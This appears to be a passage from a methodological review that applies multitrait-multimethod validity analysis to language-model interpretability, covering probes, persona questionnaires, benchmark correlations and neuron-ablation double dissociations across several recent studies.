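Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, combine behavioral and internal methods across many constructs, but these are psychological constructs rather than capabilities. They started with 272 Taiwanese university students' answers to seven questionnaires on subjects such as empathy, loneliness and life satisfaction. They used the correlations between the questionnaires' 16 subscales (120 pairs) as the human reference.

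The researchers gave a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and asked it to answer the others as that student would. They repeated this for every student and questionnaire, then calculated how the model's scores on the 16 subscales correlated across students. They also looked for the same pattern inside the models. They tested 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to predict text, and half were trained further to follow instructions.

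| Method | What the researchers compared with the human correlations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Correlations between the model's questionnaire scores | Slopes of 0.52 to 1.53 in nine models |
| Linear probe | Correlations between scores predicted from activations | Slopes of 1.38 to 1.77 in the same nine models |
| Directions in activations | Similarity between the directions for different subscales | Correlation of up to 0.66 in instruction-tuned models, at most 0.14 in base models |
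| Steering | Changes in each subscale after adding the direction for another | Correlations of 0.28 and 0.14 in two runs |

A slope of 1 means the correlations are, on average, as strong as in the human data, and a higher slope means they are exaggerated. The correlations were too weak in the smallest models' answers and exaggerated in the larger models' answers. The probes produced exaggerated correlations even in the small models. The activations may therefore contain the information needed to predict a student's scores, even if it doesn't fully affect the answers.

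But the probing procedure itself raises the slopes. When Hsu and colleagues applied it to artificial data with a correct slope of 1, it returned slopes of about 1.03 to 1.56, depending on the amount of noise. They tried to correct for this, but used a reliability estimate from a different analysis. The probes were also trained on the students' real scores, so part of the human pattern may come from those labels. The activations still contain some information about individual students. When the researchers shuffled which activations belonged to which student in one Llama model, the slope dropped from 1.70 to 0.25.

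The methods' results differ most clearly for the base models. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model had a slope of 1.28 in its answers and 1.70 with the probe, but its directions correlated only 0.13 with the human pattern. A researcher who relied on the directions would conclude that this model had almost none of the structure the other two methods detected.

Steering gave weak evidence. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one run produced a pattern that correlated 0.28 with the human one (p = 0.009). Another run, with directions calculated differently, gave 0.14 (p = 0.216). The directions in the first run were the weights of regressions trained on activations, so steering was not fully independent of probing. Hsu and colleagues call these experiments exploratory and don't claim that the model uses the directions when it answers as a student.

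### What the psychological study leaves out

These comparisons are closest to Campbell and Fiske's fourth criterion, that constructs should relate to one another in the same pattern regardless of method. Hsu and colleagues also compared the probe and the answers directly, using the 21 pairs of questionnaires. The two patterns correlated at 0.94 in the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama model and at 0.84 in the largest Qwen base model.

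Similar patterns don't guarantee that the methods agree about individual students. The probe and the model's answers might rank students differently on both loneliness and life satisfaction, yet both show the usual negative correlation between the two. To check this, researchers could correlate the probe's loneliness scores with those from the model's answers across the 272 students, and see whether this correlation is higher than the one between the probe's loneliness scores and, say, empathy scores from the answers. With 16 subscales and two methods, there would be 16 convergent, 240 same-method and 240 cross correlations.

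In the study's one comparison across models, versions whose directions matched the human pattern more closely also tended to have higher slopes in their answers, with a correlation of 0.68. Controlling for model size barely changed the correlation (0.69). But the 14 versions come from only two families, and the 95 percent interval for the 0.68 correlation runs from 0.19 to 0.87. The correlation was 0.90 among the seven instruction-tuned versions and 0.17 among the seven base versions, but with so few versions the difference was not significant (p = 0.064).

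This resembles a convergent correlation for a single capability, namely inferring a person's psychological profile. Loneliness and empathy are attributes of the students, so the 16 subscales don't count as 16 capabilities. To test capabilities, researchers would have to replace the subscales with tasks such as arithmetic and factual recall, and the students with models or test items. They wouldn't need a human reference, because they could compare the methods with one another.

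### Complete matrices of personality

Researchers have filled in every type of cell for personality, using only the models' answers. An early example, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), compares two personality questionnaires. Each trait on one questionnaire had to correlate most strongly with the same trait on the other. Two questionnaires are fairly similar methods, so this is a mild test of validity.

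Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, used methods that differ more. They asked models to play 75 well-known people and fictional characters, and measured six aspects of personality, such as assertiveness and respectfulness, in three ways:

- The persona rated itself on a questionnaire. The researchers gave it five times and took the median score.
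- The persona chose what to do in 30 everyday situations. Each option had a fixed score.
- The persona answered 18 open questions. Another language model scored each answer three times.

The researchers described the personas in five ways and used four models, which gave 20 matrices. Each matrix has 18 convergent correlations, one for every combination of six aspects and three pairs of methods, so there were 360 tests.

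| Requirement | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| Convergent correlation significantly above zero | 99% |
| Convergent correlation above the cross correlations | 79% |
| Convergent correlation above the same-method correlations | 71% |
| All three | 68% |

The average convergent correlation was 0.73. For personas based on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, it was 0.69, but 75 percent of those tests passed all three requirements. For LMSYS, a similar collection, the average was 0.61 and the pass rate was 63 percent. The data with the highest convergent correlations therefore didn't have the best discriminant validity.

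The failures were concentrated in a few aspects of personality. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test in all three datasets. For the well-known personas, creative imagination passed only 33 percent of the tests against the cross correlations and 18 percent of those against the same-method correlations. Zhang and colleagues suspect shared method variance. The choice of aspects may matter too, since creative imagination and intellectual curiosity both belong to open-mindedness, while the other four aspects each belong to a different broad trait. In the two chatbot datasets, creative imagination and intellectual curiosity were the two weakest aspects.

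All three scores for a persona came from the same model, which could make them agree for reasons unrelated to the persona. For the well-known personas, the self-ratings correlated on average 0.80 with the situation choices and 0.71 with the open answers. Correlations with the public's personality ratings were lower, at 0.62 for self-ratings, 0.57 for situation choices and 0.52 for open answers. The public ratings are noisy, so the gap doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from the shared model. One of the five descriptions stated the persona's traits outright, so consistent answers in that condition mostly show that the model can follow a description.

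This is nevertheless a real multitrait-multimethod analysis, and adding an internal method would be fairly easy. All four models have public weights, so researchers could train probes on the activations behind the answers. But the scores would still describe the personas. To build a matrix of capabilities, researchers would have to score the models themselves on tasks with correct answers, and they would need far more than four models to estimate correlations across them.

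Contreras did use models as the cases, correlating five factors from his own questionnaire with the Big Five personality traits in 25 models. The largest of the 25 correlations was 0.53, between boldness and extraversion, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests. Both instruments are questionnaires, and their factors don't correspond one to one, so the table has no true convergent correlations.

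### A scheme that excludes arithmetic and code

*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a matrix but does not fill it with data. The methods are ways of asking, such as a direct question, a paraphrase, a different language or an assigned persona. The traits are the position a model takes, the range of views it can express and the stability of its answers. An embedding model turns each answer into a point in space, so researchers can measure the distances between answers. For example, the paraphrase instability score is the average distance between the answers to several paraphrases and the center of those answers.

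Despite the title, Sakhawat and colleagues exclude capabilities in formal logic, arithmetic and executable code from the scheme. The scheme relies on small changes in text producing small changes in meaning, but replacing a plus sign with a minus sign can change a result completely.

The third trait, stability, is also a problem because it is measured by how much the answers change with the wording or language, which the design normally treats as method variance. This variance can be worth studying as a trait, as Campbell and Fiske said of response sets, but a table that uses paraphrasing as a method and sensitivity to paraphrasing as a trait can't separate the two. A test of capabilities would need a score for each capability under each way of asking, a rule for scoring exact answers, and at least one internal method.

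### Benchmarks sorted by capability and format

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, have the most useful data on capabilities. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, of which 17 covered four capability concepts and 39 covered seven safety concepts. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, then calculated how closely each pair of benchmarks agreed in ranking the models.

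Capability benchmarks of different concepts often agreed as closely as benchmarks of the same concept. For example, two reasoning benchmarks might rank the models no more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. The open models ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, and size may account for much of the agreement across concepts. Benchmarks with the same format sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks of the same concept. Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, tracked scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than scores on other bias benchmarks.

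This is not a full matrix, because nobody designed the benchmarks to cover every concept in every format. The researchers came closer with smaller groups of benchmarks, such as those for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, which used either multiple-choice questions or free answers scored by another model. A researcher could build on this by writing test items for each capability in each format, then adding probes, features and ablations for the models with public weights. Desai and colleagues have released their item-level scores, which would save much of the behavioral work. Their models come from 31 families, and some are closed, so a study using internal methods would have fewer independent models than the 32 in the invented example.

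## Do probe scores track benchmark scores?

For grammar, the largest study found almost no relationship between probe scores and benchmark scores. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover sentence structure from the activations of 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They then tested whether models with better probe scores also did better on BLiMP, a benchmark of minimal pairs. Twenty-one of the models predict the next token, as GPT-2 and Llama do, and the other 11, such as RoBERTa and T5, read the whole input at once.

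### Three syntax probes and a control

The probes predict each sentence's dependency tree, which links every word to the word it depends on. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", one link joins "prints" to "aggravate". The structural probe learns a linear map under which the distance between two words matches the number of links between them. The orthogonal structural probe does the same with a more constrained map. The head-word probe predicts which word each word depends on. Each probe's score is the share of links it gets right.

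Agarwal and colleagues trained the probes on about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed text, and mostly used the treebank to choose the layers too. They applied each probe to the grammatical sentence in every BLiMP pair only after choosing the layers, so BLiMP did not influence that choice.

A model with generally better activations might do well on both measures for reasons unrelated to syntax. The researchers therefore trained a control probe on the layers chosen for the structural and head-word probes. It predicts how far apart two words with the same part of speech are in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignore context. Unlike random labels, these distances carry real information, but about word meaning rather than syntax.

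Each regression had one data point per model:

BLiMP accuracy = intercept + slope × probe score + error

| Probe | Slope | p | Adjusted R² | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 | 0.28 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 | 0.26 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 | 0.00 |
| Control, structural probe's layer | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 | 0.25 |
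| Control, head-word probe's layer | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 | 0.38 |

R² is the share of the variance in accuracy that the probe score explains. Adjusted R² corrects for chance fit, so it can fall below zero. The correlations follow from the adjusted R² and the number of models. A slope of 0.133 means that a model whose structural probe scores 10 points higher scores about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP.

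None of the syntax probes gave a significant result. But with 32 models, the 95 percent interval for the structural probe's correlation runs from about −0.07 to 0.57, and several of the models are related. The data are therefore also compatible with a moderate correlation, so Agarwal and colleagues go too far in concluding that probing "does not at all" predict performance on the benchmark.

### One exception among 13 phenomena

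BLiMP's 67 sets of sentence pairs fall into 13 grammatical phenomena, and the researchers repeated the regressions for each one. After correction for multiple tests, only anaphor agreement, the rule that a word like "herself" must match the noun it refers to, gave significant results. The slope was 0.165 for the structural probe (p = 0.019, adjusted R² 0.268) and 0.173 for the orthogonal one (p = 0.002). For subject-verb agreement, which seems to depend at least as much on sentence structure, all three slopes were slightly negative and far from significant.

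The control probe doesn't directly explain the exception, because it was unrelated to anaphor agreement and adding it to the regression left the structural probe's slope at 0.168. But it predicted accuracy on irregular forms, such as "broke" and "broken", with an adjusted R² of 0.299 (p = 0.009). Since a probe for word meaning can predict accuracy on one of 13 grammatical phenomena, a syntax probe's success on a single phenomenon is weak evidence that the two scores have anything syntactic in common. Most models were also close to perfect on anaphor agreement (about 93 to 100 percent accuracy), and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this ceiling may have produced the result.

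Agreement was no better on individual sentences. For four difficult sets of pairs, the researchers checked only the link most relevant to the grammatical choice, such as the one from subject to verb. In three of the four sets, most models matched their probes (both right or both wrong) on 40 to 60 percent of the sentences. That much agreement could easily arise by chance. If the probe finds the link in 60 percent of sentences, the model chooses correctly in 70 percent, and their errors are unrelated, they will match in 54 percent (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3).

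They also compared whole-tree scores between the sentences each model got right and those it got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 sets had significantly higher scores for the correct sentences in at least five models.

### The results as a matrix

Across models, structural probe scores correlate strongly with orthogonal probe scores and moderately with head-word probe scores. All three probes learned from the same parsed sentences, so their agreement is close to what Campbell and Fiske call reliability, the agreement between similar methods. This agreement shows that the probes measure something repeatable about a model's activations.

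The convergent correlations, between the syntax probes and the grammar benchmark, are 0.28, 0.26 and 0.00. The control probe's correlations with the same benchmark are 0.25 and 0.38. These are the nearest thing to cross correlations, because the probe tests word meaning and the benchmark tests grammar. The syntax probes therefore do poorly on Campbell and Fiske's first criterion and fail the second.

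The same data could fill a larger matrix, because each model has a probe score and a benchmark score for all 13 phenomena. Each probe would then have 13 convergent correlations and 156 cross correlations. If the structural probe's score on anaphor sentences predicted accuracy on many unrelated phenomena as well as it predicted accuracy on anaphors, the one significant result would look like even weaker evidence about anaphors.

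### Why the correlation might be low

The models' overall accuracies on BLiMP lie between about 78 and 86 percent, and such a narrow range usually lowers correlations. Sampling error is only about 0.15 points for one model because BLiMP has 67,000 pairs, but other influences, such as the scoring rule, can easily outweigh small differences in syntactic ability. A model like RoBERTa doesn't assign an ordinary probability to a sentence, so Agarwal and colleagues had to use a substitute score based on predicting each token from the words on both sides of it.

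The probes also measure something different from what the benchmark tests. Changing "aggravate" to "aggravates" makes the example ungrammatical but doesn't change its dependency tree. A model could represent the tree perfectly and still fail to retain whether "prints" is plural. It could also retain that information until the verb without representing the whole tree in a form that a linear probe can decode.

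*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that syntax probes become less accurate when linked words are further apart or deeper in the syntax tree, while the probability the model assigns to the words has little effect. The probe's errors may therefore fall on long, deeply nested sentences whether or not those sentences are hard for the model.

### Probes for grammaticality itself

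A better match would be a probe for whether a sentence is grammatical. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, tested such a probe in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their probe is the difference between a model's average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They fitted it to examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on the 67 sets in BLiMP. It clearly beat a probe with shuffled labels on 13 percent of the sets in the smallest Pythia model and on 94 percent in the largest Qwen3 model.

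Li and Kim also scored the probe like the benchmark, by checking whether it rated the grammatical sentence in each pair higher. Across models, the probe's score ranged from 13.4 points below that of the model's own probabilities to 6.9 points above. This difference correlated 0.79 with the logarithm of model size, so the probe tended to do better relative to the probabilities in larger models. In nearly every model, some grammatical contrasts were easier to detect with the probe and others with probabilities. Li and Kim therefore treat the two measures as complementary, not interchangeable. Because probe success depends so much on size, a convergent correlation across these 25 models would be hard to interpret unless size were held constant.

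Their results include some discriminant evidence. Probes fitted to one set of BLiMP sentences succeeded in 56 percent of tests on BLiMP sets, but in only 11 percent of tests on other properties, such as truth, plausibility and how easily a sentence calls up an image. The probes are therefore fairly specific to grammar, even though they don't always agree with the benchmark.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, also found that probe scores correlated only weakly with the model's probabilities, in tests of six models. They trained a probe to distinguish 50,000 ordinary sentences from copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. On English test sets written by people, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the model's probabilities did. It was worse than the probabilities at separating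 plausible from implausible sentences.

A sentence's probability depends on its meaning and its words as well as its grammar, so a low correlation may partly reflect a limitation of the behavioral measure. Minimal pairs remove much of the effect of meaning and word choice, which can change whether the probe or the probabilities do better. On Dutch minimal pairs, probabilities beat the English-trained probe by 2 to 9 points in all four models tested, but the probe did better when the researchers ranked the same sentences without pairing them.

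### Beyond grammar

*Probing Representational Emergence in Large Language Models* (2026), a master's thesis from Kennesaw State University, covers more subjects. It probes every layer of 37 models from eight families on 27 subtasks of MMLU, a large set of exam questions. For each combination of family and subtask, it tests whether the information that probes can recover grows with accuracy. The relationship was most consistent where accuracy showed an abrupt or weak jump with scale, and less consistent where accuracy rose smoothly. Its strength also varied between families.

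This result is more encouraging than the one for syntax, and the probes' target is closer to what the benchmark tests. But the eight families average fewer than five models each, and greater model size can raise both probe and benchmark scores. The 216 combinations of family and subtask aren't independent tests, because they reuse the same 37 models. Comparing each subtask's probe scores with accuracy on the other 26 subtasks would show whether the relationship is specific to the subject.

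Other probes are trained to predict benchmark results. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains a probe to predict from a model's activations, before the model answers, whether it will succeed. On MATH problems, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.77 for a classifier that used only the words of the question. For a larger Qwen model on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the word classifier had an AUC of 0.84 and the probe 0.77. Such probes may be useful for anticipating errors, but like Bohacek and colleagues' feature scores, they can't count as a separate method in the matrix because they depend on the benchmark scores.

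It can also be hard to predict whether the correlation should be positive or negative. *Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 20 models and found that those whose activations contained more information about the toxicity of the input tended to produce less toxic text. Recognizing toxicity and producing it are different properties, and a matrix that gave both the same label would show a negative convergent correlation.

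### The same benchmark gives similar probes

Researchers can compare the directions that probes use instead of correlating scores. Kim and Lee (2026) did this in *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace* for 50 models from six architecture families and three benchmarks: MMLU, MedQA (medical exam questions) and AGIEval (questions from admission and qualification exams). For each model and benchmark, they found the small set of directions, or subspace, that best separates correct from incorrect answers. They compared these subspaces using a version of cosine similarity that doesn't depend on each model's coordinate system and is about 0.001 for random subspaces.

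The similarity between models reached 0.87 for the same benchmark, even when their architectures were unrelated. It was mostly near zero between different benchmarks, although benchmarks with similar demands partly overlapped.

If each benchmark stands for a capability, this looks like excellent convergent and discriminant validity. For instance, unrelated models would represent medical knowledge similarly to each other and differently from whatever AGIEval tests. The partial overlap between related benchmarks fits this reading.

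But a benchmark is also a method, with its own sources, question lengths, style and answer options. Probes trained on MedQA might resemble one another because their training questions were written in the same way. Kim and Lee conclude that the benchmark, not the model, determines the geometry. In their design, changing the benchmark changes both content and format, so either could explain the similarities.

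Other studies show that both explanations are realistic. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes for language learners' proficiency lost 37.9 percent of their performance on new collections of texts, apparently because they had learned the topics and languages of their training texts. In *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026), a late-layer subspace that seemed to serve logical reasoning in Qwen3-8B turned out to control the choice between the answers "1" and "2". Performance on MMLU questions also depended on this subspace when the options were "1" and "2", but not when they were "A" and "B". Answer labels alone probably don't explain Kim and Lee's result, because all three of their benchmarks consist mainly of multiple-choice questions, but differences in wording and source might.

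A direct test would be to write medical and legal questions in the styles of both MedQA and AGIEval, then train a probe on each of the four combinations. If the subspaces for medical questions stayed similar across styles, that would support the view that they reflect capability. If subspaces were instead similar whenever the style was the same, the benchmark would be acting as a measurement method.

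Near-zero similarity is also compatible with the high correlations between benchmark scores that Kearns and Zhu found. Two perpendicular directions can both become easier to read as models improve, so the probes' accuracies could rise together across models.

### Correct probes and wrong answers

Kim and Lee also found that probes matched or exceeded the accuracy of the models' own answers. Ding and Zhang (2026) describe an extreme case in *Causal Tongue-Tie*. They trained a probe only on questions that agree with common sense, then tested it on 80 that contradict it, such as questions about a story in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In all eight models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe was right on at least 96.9 percent of the test questions, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right on only 35 to 52.5 percent.

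The answer format seems to affect scores a great deal. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 26.3 percent on the plain causal question, but 98.8 percent when it had to choose between two arrows, labeled A and B, showing the two possible directions of cause. The higher score is better evidence of an unexpressed ability than the probe alone, because the model produced the correct answer itself.

The probe evidence has problems, however. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the original labels were partly confounded with question format, and they rely instead on a more carefully controlled set. On that set, the probe for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and the model's own answers were both always right, so the controlled questions support the probe but don't show a gap between the two. The probe's direction also depended on wording. The gap appeared with each of five phrasings when a new probe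 was fitted for each, but a probe fitted to one phrasing averaged only 67 percent on the others.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, asked whether models recognize what a user's request requires: outside information, some processing of the information, or a change to an external system such as a booking. Linear probes got all three right for 92.5 to 94.8 percent of 920 requests. The models themselves, given descriptions of the categories and four examples, got all three right for 54 to 69 percent.

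A classifier that only counted words and word pairs, with no access to any model's activations, scored 83 percent and also beat every model's answers. Much of the probes' lead over the models' answers may therefore come from training, since the probes and the word classifier learned from 1,600 labeled requests while each model was given four. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 6.5 to 8.8 points. On requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes scored 58 to 62 percent and the text-only classifiers at most 39 percent, which is better evidence that the activations contain information beyond surface cues.

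Probe and answer scores can also be far apart and still correlate highly. Across the four models in this study, the two scores correlate at 0.94, even though the probes score 25 to 38 points higher. Four models are far too few to trust that number, but it shows why the gap and the correlation should be reported separately. In Ding and Zhang's study, the probe scores are all near 100 percent, so they vary too little across models for a correlation to be informative.

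### Unexpressed ability or recoverable information?

A probe can recover an answer because the model has computed it, or because the probe has learned to compute it from information about the input. Either can produce high accuracy, so the comparison has to include classifiers that could succeed even if the model lacked the ability being measured.

Choo and colleagues' word counts are one such baseline, and a weaker model can serve as another. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe predicted which prompts would derail a 70-billion-parameter model, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.87 (0.5 is chance). The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a one-billion-parameter model that never produced the derailed responses. Ambiguity in the prompts explains much of the smaller model's result. The difference of about 14 points between the two models could reflect something specific to the larger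 model's behavior, or it could mean that the larger model represents the prompts in more detail.

To make the comparison fair, researchers running a study like Choo and colleagues' could also train the model to give the labels, using the same 1,600 examples as the probe. If a little training or a different answer format raised the model's accuracy to the probe's, and the model then did well on new kinds of questions, a reasonable explanation would be that it already had the ability but hadn't shown it in its answers. If only the probe succeeded, and only on wording like its training data, it would be safer to say just that the information can be recovered from the model's activations.

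Changing the activations can provide further evidence, but it needs the same care. Ding and Zhang took 42 questions that a Qwen model had answered wrongly and replaced a late-layer activation with one from a matched common-sense question. This corrected 57 percent of the answers, far more than control replacements did. But the new activation came from another question and may have carried over that question's answer. The result shows that the layer influences the answer, but not whether the original activation contained a correct answer that the model failed to use.

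## Do ablations damage one capability and spare the others?

In the largest study of this question, ablating the neurons behind grammar tasks badly damaged other grammar tasks but barely affected reasoning. The results for social reasoning are much weaker, and another study of some of the same models found no selective damage to it.

### Double dissociation

The test for this, called a double dissociation, comes from neuropsychology. One lesion harms function 1 but not function 2, and another lesion does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the prototypical example, in which damage to Broca's area of the brain impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension. The equivalent in a language model would be that ablating part A harms only task 1 and ablating part B harms only task 2.

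A single ablation is hard to interpret because some tasks break more easily than others. If an ablation lowers accuracy on arithmetic but not on subject-verb agreement, arithmetic may just be the more fragile task. But if a different ablation harms agreement and spares arithmetic, that difference in fragility can't explain both results.

Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that two tasks have separate machinery. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, damaged an artificial network that had learned to read both concrete and abstract words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that the concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the network's recurrent connections and depended less on its feed-forward ones. Damage to the recurrent connections mainly hurt concrete words, and damage to the feed-forward connections mainly hurt abstract words, although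 both kinds of word used both sets of connections. Shared machinery is less of a problem for the matrix, which only requires that two capabilities depend on the model's parts to different degrees.

Chance is a more serious problem. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism that produced apparent double dissociations, which were extreme cases of ordinary variation in performance. With 46 tasks there are 1,035 pairs, and a researcher who looks through them afterwards will probably find some that seem to dissociate. Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, reports double dissociations between a text's topic and its abstract pattern, but lists only texts where the ablation worked and doesn't say how he chose the neurons.

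### A table of ablated parts and tasks

Suppose a researcher picks 1,000 neurons for each of three capabilities and ablates one set at a time. The figures are invented and give drops in accuracy in percentage points.

| Ablated neurons | Arithmetic | Agreement | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for arithmetic | 32 | 3 | 14 |
| Chosen for agreement | 4 | 22 | 3 |
| Chosen for recall | 18 | 4 | 12 |
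| Chosen at random | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Beyond the damage caused by the random ablation, ablating the arithmetic neurons lowers arithmetic by 30 points and agreement by 1, while ablating the agreement neurons lowers agreement by 20 points and arithmetic by 2. Arithmetic and agreement therefore show a clear double dissociation. Arithmetic and recall don't, because recall drops 12 points when the arithmetic neurons are ablated and only 10 when the recall neurons are.

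A simple sum separates specific damage from the general fragility of a task and the general importance of a set of neurons, provided that these effects add up:

specificity = (damage from A to task 1 + damage from B to task 2) − (damage from A to task 2 + damage from B to task 1)

This difference is (30 + 20) − (1 + 2) = 47 for arithmetic and agreement, and (30 + 10) − (12 + 16) = 12 for arithmetic and recall. The recall neurons may therefore be slightly specialized, even though the arithmetic neurons matter more for both tasks. Damage averages 20 points on the intended task and 5.7 on the others, which looks reasonably good but hides the weak separation between arithmetic and recall.

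Such a table provides discriminant evidence about the ablation scores before anyone correlates them with benchmarks or probes. It is not a multitrait-multimethod matrix, because it contains drops in accuracy rather than correlations, and all of them come from one method.

### Selective damage across 46 tasks

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) fills in a table of this kind for six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. It groups 46 short tasks into four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. A social reasoning item might ask how someone feels after winning a competition.

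Every task consists of paired problems with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". Han and colleagues scored each neuron as follows:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

A neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to the two problems and, according to the gradient, influences the answer. For each task, the researchers kept the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest positive scores, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons per model.

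They then ran the model on a different task and set the chosen neurons to the values those neurons would have had on the alternative version of each problem. Testing on a different task matters because neurons chosen for their effect on addition problems would almost inevitably affect those same problems.

| Domain | Tasks | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks outside the domain | Drop in the domain from outside neurons |
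|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Over all pairs of tasks, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains. All six models showed this pattern. The researchers compared these averages with those from 10,000 random assignments of tasks to domains, so the result doesn't depend on a few striking pairs. Starting accuracy was similar in the four domains (81 to 85 percent), so it can't explain much of the difference.

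Social reasoning is the exception. Ablating its neurons damaged social tasks about four times as much as other tasks (p = 0.074), and about twice as much as ablating other domains' neurons did (p = 0.146), but neither difference is significant.

The averages within domains probably overstate how far the damage generalizes, because many of the tasks are very similar. Eight of the 20 formal tasks are arithmetic problems that differ only in the operation, the number of operands and whether the numbers appear as digits or words. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples. On Campbell and Fiske's scale, damage that carries over between such similar tasks is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity.

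Han and colleagues checked whether similar wording could explain why tasks in one domain share neurons. Domain still predicted the overlap after they controlled for prompt similarity, although the effect was much smaller when they measured similarity with sentence embeddings than with simpler methods. They checked only the overlap between sets of neurons, not the damage from ablating them. Three of the social tasks also use two worked examples, so it would be useful to test whether ablating the physical neurons harms those three more than the other six.

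### Units that failed to single out social reasoning

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) got a much less encouraging result in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They studied mathematics and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel) in 11 language models and five vision-language models, which also take images as input.

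Their method comes from brain imaging, where researchers find a region by comparing its activity in two conditions. For theory of mind, they gave the models ten stories about a person with a false belief and ten about an outdated photograph or other representation. Both kinds involve false information, but only the first requires reasoning about a mind. For mathematics, they used 100 sums with numbers between 100 and 200, and another 100 with numbers between 1 and 20. They ranked units by a t-value, which is large when a unit is consistently more active in the first condition, and set the top 1 percent to zero.

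Ablating these units did not lower accuracy significantly more than the control ablations on any of six benchmarks. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, ablating the units chosen for mathematics lowered accuracy more than ablating the units chosen for theory of mind. Jamaa and colleagues don't report how ablating the theory-of-mind units affected mathematics, but the theory-of-mind results alone rule out a double dissociation.

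Ablating the supposedly least active units hurt performance on the MATH benchmark significantly more than ablating the top units or random ones. The least active units were those with the lowest t-values, so they may have been strongly active on easy sums and less active on hard ones. A unit that responds to small numbers could easily matter for mathematics. Units with t-values near zero would have been a better control.

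### What could explain the difference?

The choice of models is an unlikely explanation, because both studies include Mistral-Small-24B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. The procedures differ in almost every other respect.

| | Han and colleagues | Jamaa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rule | Estimated effect on the answer | Difference in activation between two conditions |
| Material for selection | 204 to 2,664 pairs per task | 20 stories, 200 sums |
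| Parts | Feedforward neurons | Outputs of whole transformer blocks |
| Share ablated | 0.1 percent | 1 percent |
| Replacement | Value from the alternative problem | Zero |
| Control | Neurons chosen for other domains | Random units and those with the lowest t-values |
| Test | Short problems in a similar style | Existing benchmarks with lettered answers |

The type of ablation explains some of the difference in effect size, but not the whole result. Han and colleagues repeated their experiment on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, this time setting the neurons to zero. Zeroing formal neurons lowered accuracy on formal tasks by 6.2 points, compared with 32.9 when the researchers used values from the alternative problem, which push the model towards a wrong answer. Accuracy outside the domain still fell by only 0.7 points. For social reasoning, zeroing lowered accuracy by 1.5 points within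 the domain and 0.6 outside it. Jamaa and colleagues could easily have missed an effect that small, since one of their benchmarks has 231 questions and an accuracy of 80 percent on it has a standard error of about 2.6 points.

Ablating more neurons makes the damage less specific to one domain, but the damage is still larger within domains than across them. When Han and colleagues raised the share of neurons ablated in the same Qwen model from 0.1 to 1 percent, the average drop was 29.0 points within domains and 6.2 across them. At 5 percent, the drops were 43.0 and 16.6 points.

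The selection rule is a more plausible cause. A unit can be more active during stories about beliefs without affecting the answers, and Jamaa and colleagues' rule would still select it. With only ten stories per condition, chance could also account for some selections. Even if no unit distinguished the two kinds of story, about 1 percent of units would have t-values above 2.55. The kind of unit matters too, because a block's output also carries information from earlier layers, so setting an entry to zero can remove information unrelated to the chosen task.

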